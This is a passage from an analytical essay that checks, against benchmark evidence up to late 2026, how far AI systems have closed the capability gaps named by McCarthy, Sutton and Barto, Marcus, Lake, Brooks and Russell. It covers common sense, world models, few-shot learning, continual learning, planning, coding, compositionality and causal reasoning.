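Cause and effect is missing from Sutton and Barto's six issues for a similar reason. An agent that learns what follows from its own actions is already learning about causes. Suppose a barometer's needle is low on 30 days out of 100, and it rains on 24 of those days but on only 7 of the other 70. A system that only watches will learn that a low needle means an 80% chance of rain. An agent that pushes the needle down on randomly chosen days will see rain on about 31% of them, the overall rate. Its model will correctly predict that pushing the needle doesn't bring rain, and nobody has to give it a separate concept of cause.

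This works only for actions the agent can try. It can't raise interest rates to see what happens, and if it learns from records of what central bankers did, it also has to account for why they did it. Marcus was writing mainly about networks that learned from fixed collections of examples and so couldn't try actions.

### Silence and denial

An author who left out an item may have had no view about it. McCarthy mentioned "others that might have been listed", and Lake and colleagues said their list was not meant to be complete. Russell's omissions are better evidence of his views, because he could think of nothing else very important that a system with his four breakthroughs would lack. He told getAbstract that nobody had worked out how to coexist safely with superintelligent machines, which was the subject of his own book, but safety was not one of his four because they were steps towards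 building such machines. The row for transparency, reliability and safety is contested partly because it concerns whether people can rely on a machine, while most of the authors were listing what a machine must be able to do.

Some items also depended on whom the author was arguing with. Brooks admitted that he was "having a little fun" with his item on programming. He aimed it at people who feared that a superintelligence would improve itself by rewriting its own code, and no other list was a reply to that fear. Lake's team had built a system that wrote small programs, but they used these to represent handwritten characters.

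Open denial of a gap is rarer. In the clearest case, Lake's team had suggested building in ideas about objects and other agents, and Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* advised against it. Sutton rejected their remedy but not the need for the knowledge. He wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

Brooks replied about a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Engineers build convolution into image networks and choose a network and a training regime for each problem, and people label the pictures. Brooks thought that labelling enough pictures to teach a network that stop signs are red builds in knowledge just as much as adding a stage that corrects for lighting does. He called the claim that AI succeeds without human involvement "sleight of hand".

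Brooks also objected to how much power AI used, writing that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20. A reader asked whether the total energy used was roughly equal, since people need some 10,000 hours to master a skill. At 20 watts, that comes to 200 kilowatt-hours, which a 2,500-watt machine would use in 80 hours. Brooks answered that people need 10,000 hours to become experts, but children learn many concepts in seconds.

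His point about design is strong, because Sutton had conceded the example of convolution. His point about labels is narrower, because it applies to pictures that people label for training. Text that people wrote for one another already contains a great deal of knowledge that no AI researcher had to supply. Learning everything may be expensive, as he objects, but it could still work.

Each side can also draw on what Russell told Ford, in *Stuart J. Russell*, about the early versions of Google's self-driving car. These cars followed logical rules, and the engineers were adding new ones every day for situations such as a girl cycling the wrong way round a roundabout. Russell thought this design would probably never work, which supports Sutton's warning about hand-written knowledge. But he proposed that the car look ahead to the consequences of its possible actions, which requires some model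 of how cars and cyclists behave.

Lake's team had already faced a milder version of Sutton's objection. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that a learner can fit an internal model to its own tasks. Newton's mechanics is good enough for most everyday purposes but too crude for particle physics, so a designer can't choose one level of detail that suits every task. They also disputed the supporting role that Lake's team gave to model-free learning, which they thought might be a "first-class" approach, given its successes in games, navigation and robotics.

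Brooks and Russell disagreed about perception. Brooks wrote that computer vision was nowhere near solved. Russell told Ford that researchers had had the tools for perception for decades, and had lacked only the large datasets, very large networks and fast hardware to use them properly. They could both be right, because they were judging different abilities. Russell meant achievements such as accurate dictation, while Brooks had in mind perhaps a hundred tricks of human perception, such as hearing over the telephone that someone is standing in a large empty building. A reader who relied only on Russell would have dropped perception from the list of gaps.

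### What none of the six named

None of the lists includes the possibility that more data and computing power could close many gaps at once. That is a way to close gaps rather than a gap itself, but it affects how to read every other item. Sutton came closest, in his essay rather than in the textbook's list. He recommended methods that can use ever more computation, but he didn't predict that one kind of training, such as predicting text, would bring progress on language, common sense and programming at the same time.

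The others considered parts of the idea but did not accept it. Lake and colleagues called learning to learn across many tasks "conceivably one route" to their ingredients, but doubted that conventional networks would get far enough this way. Marcus allowed that infinite data might leave little need for other techniques, but opened his section on limits by noting that data are never infinite. Russell described larger datasets and faster machines closing most of the gap in perception, but denied that they would produce the breakthroughs on his list.

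The omission matters because the authors mostly treated their items as separate problems, even when they expected progress on one to help with others. Russell took some comfort from the number of breakthroughs still missing. If a single change can bring several of them closer, their number is a poor guide to how much time is left.

It is harder to tell whether any list named a system's ability to recognize what it doesn't know. Suppose two programs can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses at the other 30 and gets them all wrong. The second answers "I don't know" to 25 of them and gets only 5 wrong. Both give the same number of correct answers, but people can rely on the second far more.

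McCarthy nearly named this ability. He wrote that a robot's mental world includes "meta-information about the information it has or can obtain", and a robot that keeps track of what it knows could also notice what it doesn't. It would be fair to credit him with the item under introspection, but his essay doesn't discuss programs that are confidently wrong.

Brooks and Russell also came close to naming this gap, but they discussed different kinds of uncertainty. Brooks expected that a robot in a damaged house would at best notice abnormal conditions and shut itself down, and would more probably carry on, as a robot vacuum cleaner might after running over dog mess. He treated this as a failure to diagnose the house, though it is also a failure to recognise that the situation is beyond the robot's abilities. Russell told getAbstract that he wanted machines to remain uncertain about what people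 want, so that they would ask first and let people switch them off. Such a machine could still be overconfident about other subjects, such as chemistry.

No one listed very uneven ability either, in which one system performs like an expert at some tasks and fails at easier ones. Marcus described deep-learning systems as "quite good at some large fraction of a given domain, yet easily fooled", which is unevenness within a single domain. In a footnote he recalled older networks that had learned the past tense of English verbs but turned "mail" into "membled" and "tour" into "toureder". Brooks warned that a program can pass a Japanese college entrance exam without the general competence of a student who passes it. He concluded that such programs were narrow, which is different from having very broad abilities with unexpected weaknesses.

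Russell came close with a different argument. He told Ford that machines would probably never be comparable to people, because a machine that could read at all could soon read every book ever written. He expected it to shoot ahead once it got past "kindergarten reading level". Brooks's goals and the early ingredients that Lake's team named also follow the order in which children develop. It is natural to assume from that order that a machine will match a two-year-old before it can do a graduate's work.

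## Where the widely named gaps stand in 2026

The leading models of 2026 did not gain abilities in the order children do, so each gap needs its own test. A gap is "largely met" if the best systems can do what the authors said was missing, about as well as a capable adult, in most of the settings the authors had in mind. It is "partly met" if they can do it in only some of those settings, and "not met" if they still can't do it or if people have to do the essential part for them. These ratings do not depend on whether a system uses the mechanism an author asked for.

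Common sense, world models, learning quickly, learning without forgetting, and planning each get a separate verdict here, although the first two share a row in the table, as do the next two.

### Common sense in text

To pass, a system should answer new questions about ordinary events as well as most adults, when the wording doesn't give the answer away.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist from the logic-based school, proposed the best-known test of this kind in 2011. One of its questions uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so Levesque expected that a machine would need to know something about containers to answer correctly. He called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published one in 1972.

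In the first public contest on Winograd schemas, in 2016, the best program got 58% of the questions right. By 2019, neural networks trained on large amounts of text were getting about 90% on the standard set of 273. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the networks were relying partly on which words tend to occur together. They collected 44,000 new problems and filtered out those that a simple program could solve by such associations. On the remaining problems, the best network scored 79%, against 94% for people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Marcus, Davis and three co-authors later accepted that machines had solved the original schemas, but argued that this didn't show the machines had common sense.

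Later tests were designed so that the shortcut would lead to the wrong answer. SimpleBench, a set of about 200 multiple-choice questions, includes one that looks like an exercise in averages. Someone drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg is cooking, and the question is how many whole cubes are left at the end. The answer is none, because they melt. Nine people averaged 84% on SimpleBench. The best model scored 42% in September 2024 and 76% in November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found rapid gains in common-sense reasoning over twelve months that included part of 2025.

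The remaining eight-point difference is not strong evidence of a gap today, because the comparison group had only nine people and models have improved a great deal since November 2025. The common-sense gap has largely closed for questions in text.

Russell came closest to predicting how. He expected machines to get most of their knowledge by reading, though he thought they would need some added by hand to escape the spiral of errors that had trapped NELL. Language models avoided the spiral because they only have to predict the next word, which they can do without first settling on a list of beliefs, and the text shows whether each prediction was right. Nobody had to write McCarthy's database for them. Russell was wrong, however, that the missing breakthroughs had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines. Both mattered a lot for this half of "language and common sense".

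### World models

A system with a good world model should be able to predict what happens next in an unfamiliar setting, including the effects of its own actions.

Researchers test a system's grasp of everyday physics with a method borrowed from the study of infants. They show it two films, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible film, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and has vanished when the screen is lifted. The system passes if its predictions are further off for the impossible film. In February 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network that had learned from ordinary videos by predicting abstract descriptions of hidden parts rather than their exact pixels. It was right on 98% of the film pairs in an established set called IntPhys, where guessing would give 50%. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that could take in video,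 did little better than guessing.

A version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of video still did better than chance. Lake and colleagues had thought genuine intuitive physics was unlikely to emerge from training a fairly generic network. This result is evidence against that view for the simplest parts of intuitive physics, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist. But when another team at Meta released IntPhys 2 four months later, with the same kind of question set in more complex scenes, most models performed at chance, while people were nearly perfect. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed counting the objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the tasks that were surprisingly hard for leading systems, though newer models may do better.

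The evidence from late 2026 is about simpler, artificial worlds. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests that Chollet began in 2019. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player gets no explanation and has to find out by acting which squares form an object, what the actions do and how to win.

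OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this largely by writing down rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. Zeng and colleagues had already built Schema, a system that makes a language model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and correct it when a prediction fails. Schema then uses the program to plan before making a real move. With the same weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without Schema and 95% with it. Part of the gain came from giving games that scored below 80 a second run with more reasoning and counting the better result.

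Other groups found similar results. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986. Tycho also tests an executable model of the game before planning with it. Another system, Retrodict, is not allowed to make a move based on a new theory until the theory has reproduced the recorded history of the game.

The gap in world models has partly closed. The best systems can match people at figuring out an unfamiliar world that has a few clean rules. The evidence is older and weaker for messier settings, such as the one where Brooks's care robot has to help someone out of bed.

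The mechanism in these games is an odd mixture of what the authors wanted. Sutton and Barto asked for a model that an agent learns from its own experience. Schema's agent learns one, but by writing programs rather than adjusting weights. Lake and colleagues thought people run something like a game engine in their heads, and the programs Schema's language model writes for itself are small game engines.

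### Learning a new task from few examples

The fairest test, which Lake and colleagues applied to Frostbite, is whether a system can do as well as a person on an unfamiliar task after about the same amount of experience with that task.

The first sign that large language models might manage this came in 2020, when OpenAI published its work on GPT-3. Developers had usually adapted a network to a new task by training it further. GPT-3's designers left the weights unchanged and put a few examples in the input, followed by a new case, a method called in-context learning. For instance, they told the model that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote one about a little girl who got excited during a game of tag. Two years earlier, Marcus had said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition, using another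 made-up word, "schmister", as his example.

Nobody had designed this ability as a separate component. Text is full of patterns that start and then continue, such as lists, tables and translated phrases. A network that picks up a pattern from the preceding text predicts the next word better, so training on prediction reinforces this ability.

GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles Chollet had published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5%, and that December OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 76%. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules. The table gives selected scores for 2026 from ARC Prize's *Results*.

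| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
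| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In 2016 the deep Q-network still played Frostbite badly after hundreds of hours of play. ARC-AGI-3 is the best match for the Frostbite comparison because its score depends on how many actions a player needs. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as first-time human players. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score on the games ARC Prize keeps private was 0.51%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

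The two smaller models in the table show that a model can have the earlier ability without this one. Inkling 2 Small solves four out of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where it is given the examples, but almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, where it has to find them itself.

The near-perfect scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. By December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a best score of 81.2% with the standard harness, from Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same harness. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with human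 players, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models.

Cost is the remaining objection. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000, and its 62.7% score cost about $26,000. More reasoning lowered the cost. With the standard harness, a medium level of reasoning cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because the model wasted so many moves. A human player would charge less, but the price is falling quickly. Systems in the ARC Prize competition have to run offline on modest hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

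The gap in learning from few examples has largely closed, at least for tasks that a model can take in as text or images. It has closed in the sense that Lake and colleagues insisted on, which allows a machine to bring earlier knowledge to a new task, as people do. People had the advantage in prior knowledge at the video game Frostbite, but that is now reversed, since a language model has read far more than any player. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which takes prior knowledge and practice into account, the models would get less credit for the same score. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that got 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That would have been an excellent result in 2025, but it is far below the scores of systems built on large language models.

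Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues were closest to right about the mechanism, because they had expected general-purpose training on many tasks to be enough. But the way the networks handle a new puzzle looks more like what their critics wanted. Frieder's agents write programs that transform the grids, test them on the examples and revise them. This is close to Chollet's picture of a system that writes small programs for itself, and to Lake's program for handwritten characters. The network produces these symbolic programs without anyone having built symbols into it.

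### Continual learning

Sutton and Barto's requirement is harder to meet. A system that does the same job for months should get better at it, including in ways nobody has written down, without getting worse at anything else.

Deployed language models mostly fail the first part because their developers fix the weights before release. If a user spends Monday explaining how her company files its invoices, the model still has the same weights on Tuesday, and it can use her explanation only if other software has kept a record and puts it back into the input.

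Such records are now good enough to hide much of the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at ARC-AGI-3. The company traced much of the trouble to memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The score tripled when it switched on one setting that kept the model's earlier reasoning and another that condensed the history when it got too long. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Much of what had looked like an inability to learn was forgetting, which OpenAI fixed without changing the model's weights.

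Frieder's system shows how much agents can do with written notes. Each agent tries short bursts of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The agent keeps these files when its input fills up and it has to start with a fresh one. The system does no training on the test games. One version did load different weights after six hours, but those had been trained beforehand.

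Notes have a great advantage over weights because adding a new note doesn't damage the old ones. The delivery robot that forgot about carpets after a run of bare floors could have avoided the problem by writing "carpet: 10 minutes" in a file. But if someone removes the carpet, the robot has to find the old note, recognize that it no longer applies, and revise any conclusions it drew from it. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on this and concluded that models don't revise their beliefs reliably, often changing one answer but leaving related ones as they were. They credit new memory systems with large improvements in what models retain, but describe the memory as still "largely external to the model". Much of the research they reviewed tested older models, so it is better evidence about the design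 than about how often a model of late 2026 makes such mistakes.

A more basic limit is that notes hold only what someone can put into words or code. An experienced nurse can tell that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and a year of her notes would not give a newcomer the same ability.

Researchers are trying to update the weights themselves without erasing what a network already knows. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used a network that has a very large bank of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any given word. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used heavily and other text seldom used. After ordinary training on the new facts, the network's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 89%. With their method, it learned as many new facts and the score fell by 11%.

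Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published another method in January 2026, based on in-context learning. The model first does a task with a worked example in its input, then trains to give similar answers without the example. Because the model generates these answers itself, training on them disrupts its existing abilities less than training on text from another source would. In their experiments, a single model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

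Long training can also make a network lose the ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 paper that Sutton co-wrote, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two kinds of picture, then two others, and so on. It got 89% right on an early pair but only 77% on the two-thousandth. Continual backprop, the algorithm Sutton now has high hopes for, prevents this by regularly replacing a few of the least useful units with new ones.

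These results are promising, but they cover sequences of facts, pictures or short tasks, and none comes near months of varied work. The need for continual learning has not been met. Sutton and Barto wanted agents that learn from each experience as it happens, and the industry has largely worked around this by giving a fixed network an external memory. That memory has proved more useful than their list would suggest, though they had already called one such store of old experience, the replay buffer, a workaround.

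### Planning at several levels

To pass this test, a system should finish a job that takes a skilled person several days, choosing the intermediate steps itself and changing them when they don't work.

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR first pays professionals to do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

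*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty in human working time. It isn't how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

METR (2026) reported that by early 2026 even an enlarged set of tasks had relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. In May it warned that its estimates of how long a task models could finish were unreliable above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) extended the measure to much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In March 2025 the limit was about an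 hour. The length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These numbers are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which come only from people who finished the task. The doubling time hardly changed, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

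Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent progress is more impressive than the early progress because it has been in the range where longer tasks are harder.

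A 50% horizon is also a weak measure of reliability. If *β* = 1, for example, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 10 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. Failures are also spread unevenly among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

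The bigger limitation is that the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR compares an agent's position to that of a new employee or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and it expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In November it tried some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when models were asked to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A researcher needs both skills to plan a project, because planning requires judging which steps are worth taking.

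Tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI, gave six models tasks from the organisation's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI to estimate the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time inside the two companies. His ratios of 133 and 177 imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, against 26.7 hours on an extrapolation from test scores. This contrast overstates the gap. The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction from Epoch AI's index, not a METR measurement, and the ratios drop to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models. Some of the work inside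 a company may also be impossible for anyone. But even a much smaller ratio would mean that models plan far better in a tidy setting than in an untidy one, and METR had also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, unlike METR's tasks, requires the player to work out what the goal is. It also gives no intermediate points like those that guided the deep Q-network towards the igloo in Frostbite. Astra found the goals and reached them in fewer moves than most people did.

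The gap in planning at several levels has partly closed. The best systems can carry out multi-day jobs when the goal is clear and the result is easy to check, and they can find intermediate goals in a small, unfamiliar environment. They are much less reliable when nobody has said exactly what a good result would be.

They did this in a different way from what Russell or Sutton and Barto expected. A language model's plan is a few lines of text, such as "reproduce the bug, find the cause, write a test", rather than a set of options with learned predictions attached. The model learned these steps from the many descriptions programmers have written. Russell had said that people inherit most of their large actions from their culture, and models have inherited them too. Reinforcement learning then improved the plans, most of all in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result and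 reward the model for it. None of these tests covers Russell's hardest case, in which a robot has to discover, without any text to learn from, that standing up is worth trying.

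## Where the contested gaps stand in 2026

The same three verdicts apply to the ten contested gaps. One of these gaps is the ability to decide which ideas are worth spending time on, which a system already needs when it works on a long project for hours.

### Managing thought

McCarthy wanted machines to judge whether they were spending their thinking time well, and Russell wanted them to combine many kinds of thinking, as a Go player does. To close this gap, a system should think longer about hard problems than easy ones and give up on an approach that isn't working.

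A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, so it can do more computation on a problem only by writing more. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that this extra computation brought particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science.

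In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained its training method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model made several attempts at each problem, and a program gave each attempt a reward, *r*, mainly for a correct answer. Training then made the model more likely to write what it had written in the better attempts, and less likely to write what it had written in the worse ones, in proportion to

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

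If one of four attempts is correct, that attempt gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. In one version, the model received no examples of good reasoning. Its answers still grew from hundreds of words to thousands during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Some of the extra length was an unintended effect of the training method. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that the method spread each penalty over the whole answer. A wrong answer of 100 words lost 0.0058 per word, but one of 1,000 words lost only 0.00058, so training did less to discourage long wrong answers. Removing this effect shortened answers without making the model less accurate.

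A reasoning model controls how long it thinks, within limits that people set. Developers usually offer several levels of effort. Models have both stopped too early and thought for too long. *s1* (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) raised a model's competition score from 50% to 57% by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Xingyu Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that worked out 2 + 3 thirteen times before answering.

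The best evidence that models can direct their own thinking comes from mathematical research, where nobody knows in advance which approach will work. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, so a fast search for counterexamples can't explain most of those results.

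The amount of human direction varied. According to Marcus, Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis. But Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published a faster way to find the set of links that connects a network with the lowest total weight, wrote that their main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (quoted in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

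Akinrele and colleagues, however, describe models as weak at monitoring themselves, which limits their ability to notice and correct failures in their own reasoning. In February, Bengio and colleagues also listed recovering from basic errors in long jobs as a weakness. Most of this evidence predates the mathematical results, but a laboratory can get a proof by running many attempts and discarding the failures, so each attempt requires less judgment. The gap is largely closed, though the evidence is strongest for problems whose answers a person or program can check.

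### Writing programs

Brooks's item required a system to work out what unfamiliar code does, fix it and write new code. The best-known test, SWE-bench, gives a system a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the system's fix. In October 2023, the best model in the original study fixed 2% of the bugs. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 81% of a subset that people had checked for fairness.

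The share of code written by AI at leading laboratories has risen just as steeply. In October 2024 Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic told Fortune in January 2026 that its figure was 70% to 90%. By October, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

AI can write most of a laboratory's code without doing most of the work. At DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in November 2026.

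Brooks had shown that his colleagues struggled to understand a routine once he replaced its names with single letters. Cuong Chi Le and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on language models in *When Names Disappear*. Without meaningful names, the models tended to describe the code line by line instead of explaining its purpose. They also got worse at predicting the code's output, even though the output doesn't depend on names. Relying on names in this way is a real weakness, though people have much the same one.

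In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called the field narrow. The gap has largely closed. The work left to people is mostly deciding what to build and checking that the result is what they wanted, and Brooks's item covered neither.

### Compositionality

In Lake and Baroni's 2017 test, a network had to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. Networks trained on a random 80% of about 20,000 commands got 99.8% of the rest right. But when the training set contained "jump" only by itself and the other verbs in every combination, networks got at most 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

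Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard network on a long series of small tasks, each with its own made-up words and rules. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would be three red circles. People interpreted new combinations correctly about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. The network had no built-in symbols. But it still failed completely on the 2017 commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in its training.

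Large language models had already overcome that obstacle with some help. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had a model break each command into shorter ones and translate them in order. With 14 examples and no further training, the model translated 99.7% of the longer commands correctly. The researchers designed this procedure, but reasoning models now break problems down without being told to.

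*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Florian Redhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks need any special design to handle new combinations. Plain networks learned to do so as their size and training data increased, as long as the training tasks covered the possible combinations well enough. ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize designed partly to require several interacting rules at once, was very hard for models in early 2025. The best models now solve over 95% of it.

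Compositionality is largely met in language and code. The main evidence against this is Apple's 2025 study, in which models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with many discs. The solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, so 15 discs need 32,767. Alex Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models ran out of room to write down the moves, and that they did well when he asked for a program to generate them. Apple had also included some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted the models' answers as failures. Writing a general program is better evidence of compositionality than listing thousands of moves, though following a long procedure without error is also useful.

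### Cause and effect

A model that has read that smoking causes cancer can say so without inferring anything. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs such as altitude and temperature and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, but it had partly memorised the public collection that the pairs came from.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) by using letters instead of real things. Suppose A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, and A and B are unrelated. If no other factor is involved, A and B must both cause C. If C caused them both, or if A affected B through C, A and B would be correlated. Most of the 17 models tested did little better than chance on such problems. Further training helped, but the models failed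 again when the researchers changed the letters or the wording.

These models answered without the long reasoning that came later. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* (2025), Hanna Dettki, Lake and two colleagues compared four somewhat newer models with people. They described two causes of the same effect and asked how likely one event was, given the others. In a simple problem of this kind, an alarm goes off whenever there is smoke or steam, each present 10% of the time, independently of the other. When the alarm sounds, the chance of smoke is 0.1/0.19, or 53%. Finding steam lowers the chance of smoke back to 10%, because the steam already explains the alarm. GPT-4o and Claude often came closer to the correct probabilities than people did.

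Pearl objected that a system can't learn about interventions by fitting patterns in data. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) overcame part of this limitation in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a network only to imitate records of someone else's experiments. The network could then run its own experiments in new cases and use the results to find causal links it had never seen in training. The internet contains many descriptions of experiments, so a language model may learn how to investigate causes by reading. The best models also work out what their actions do in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

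Belle and Marcus still consider this gap unmet, but the research they cite for that claim is older than all of these studies. The gap is largely met if it is defined narrowly as telling causation from correlation. The best systems do this at least as well as most adults when the problem is in text or a small simulated world. There is much less evidence about messy physical situations, and the same lack of evidence limited the verdict on world models.

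### Perception and manipulation

Perception and manipulation need separate verdicts, because a robot can see an object perfectly well and still drop it.

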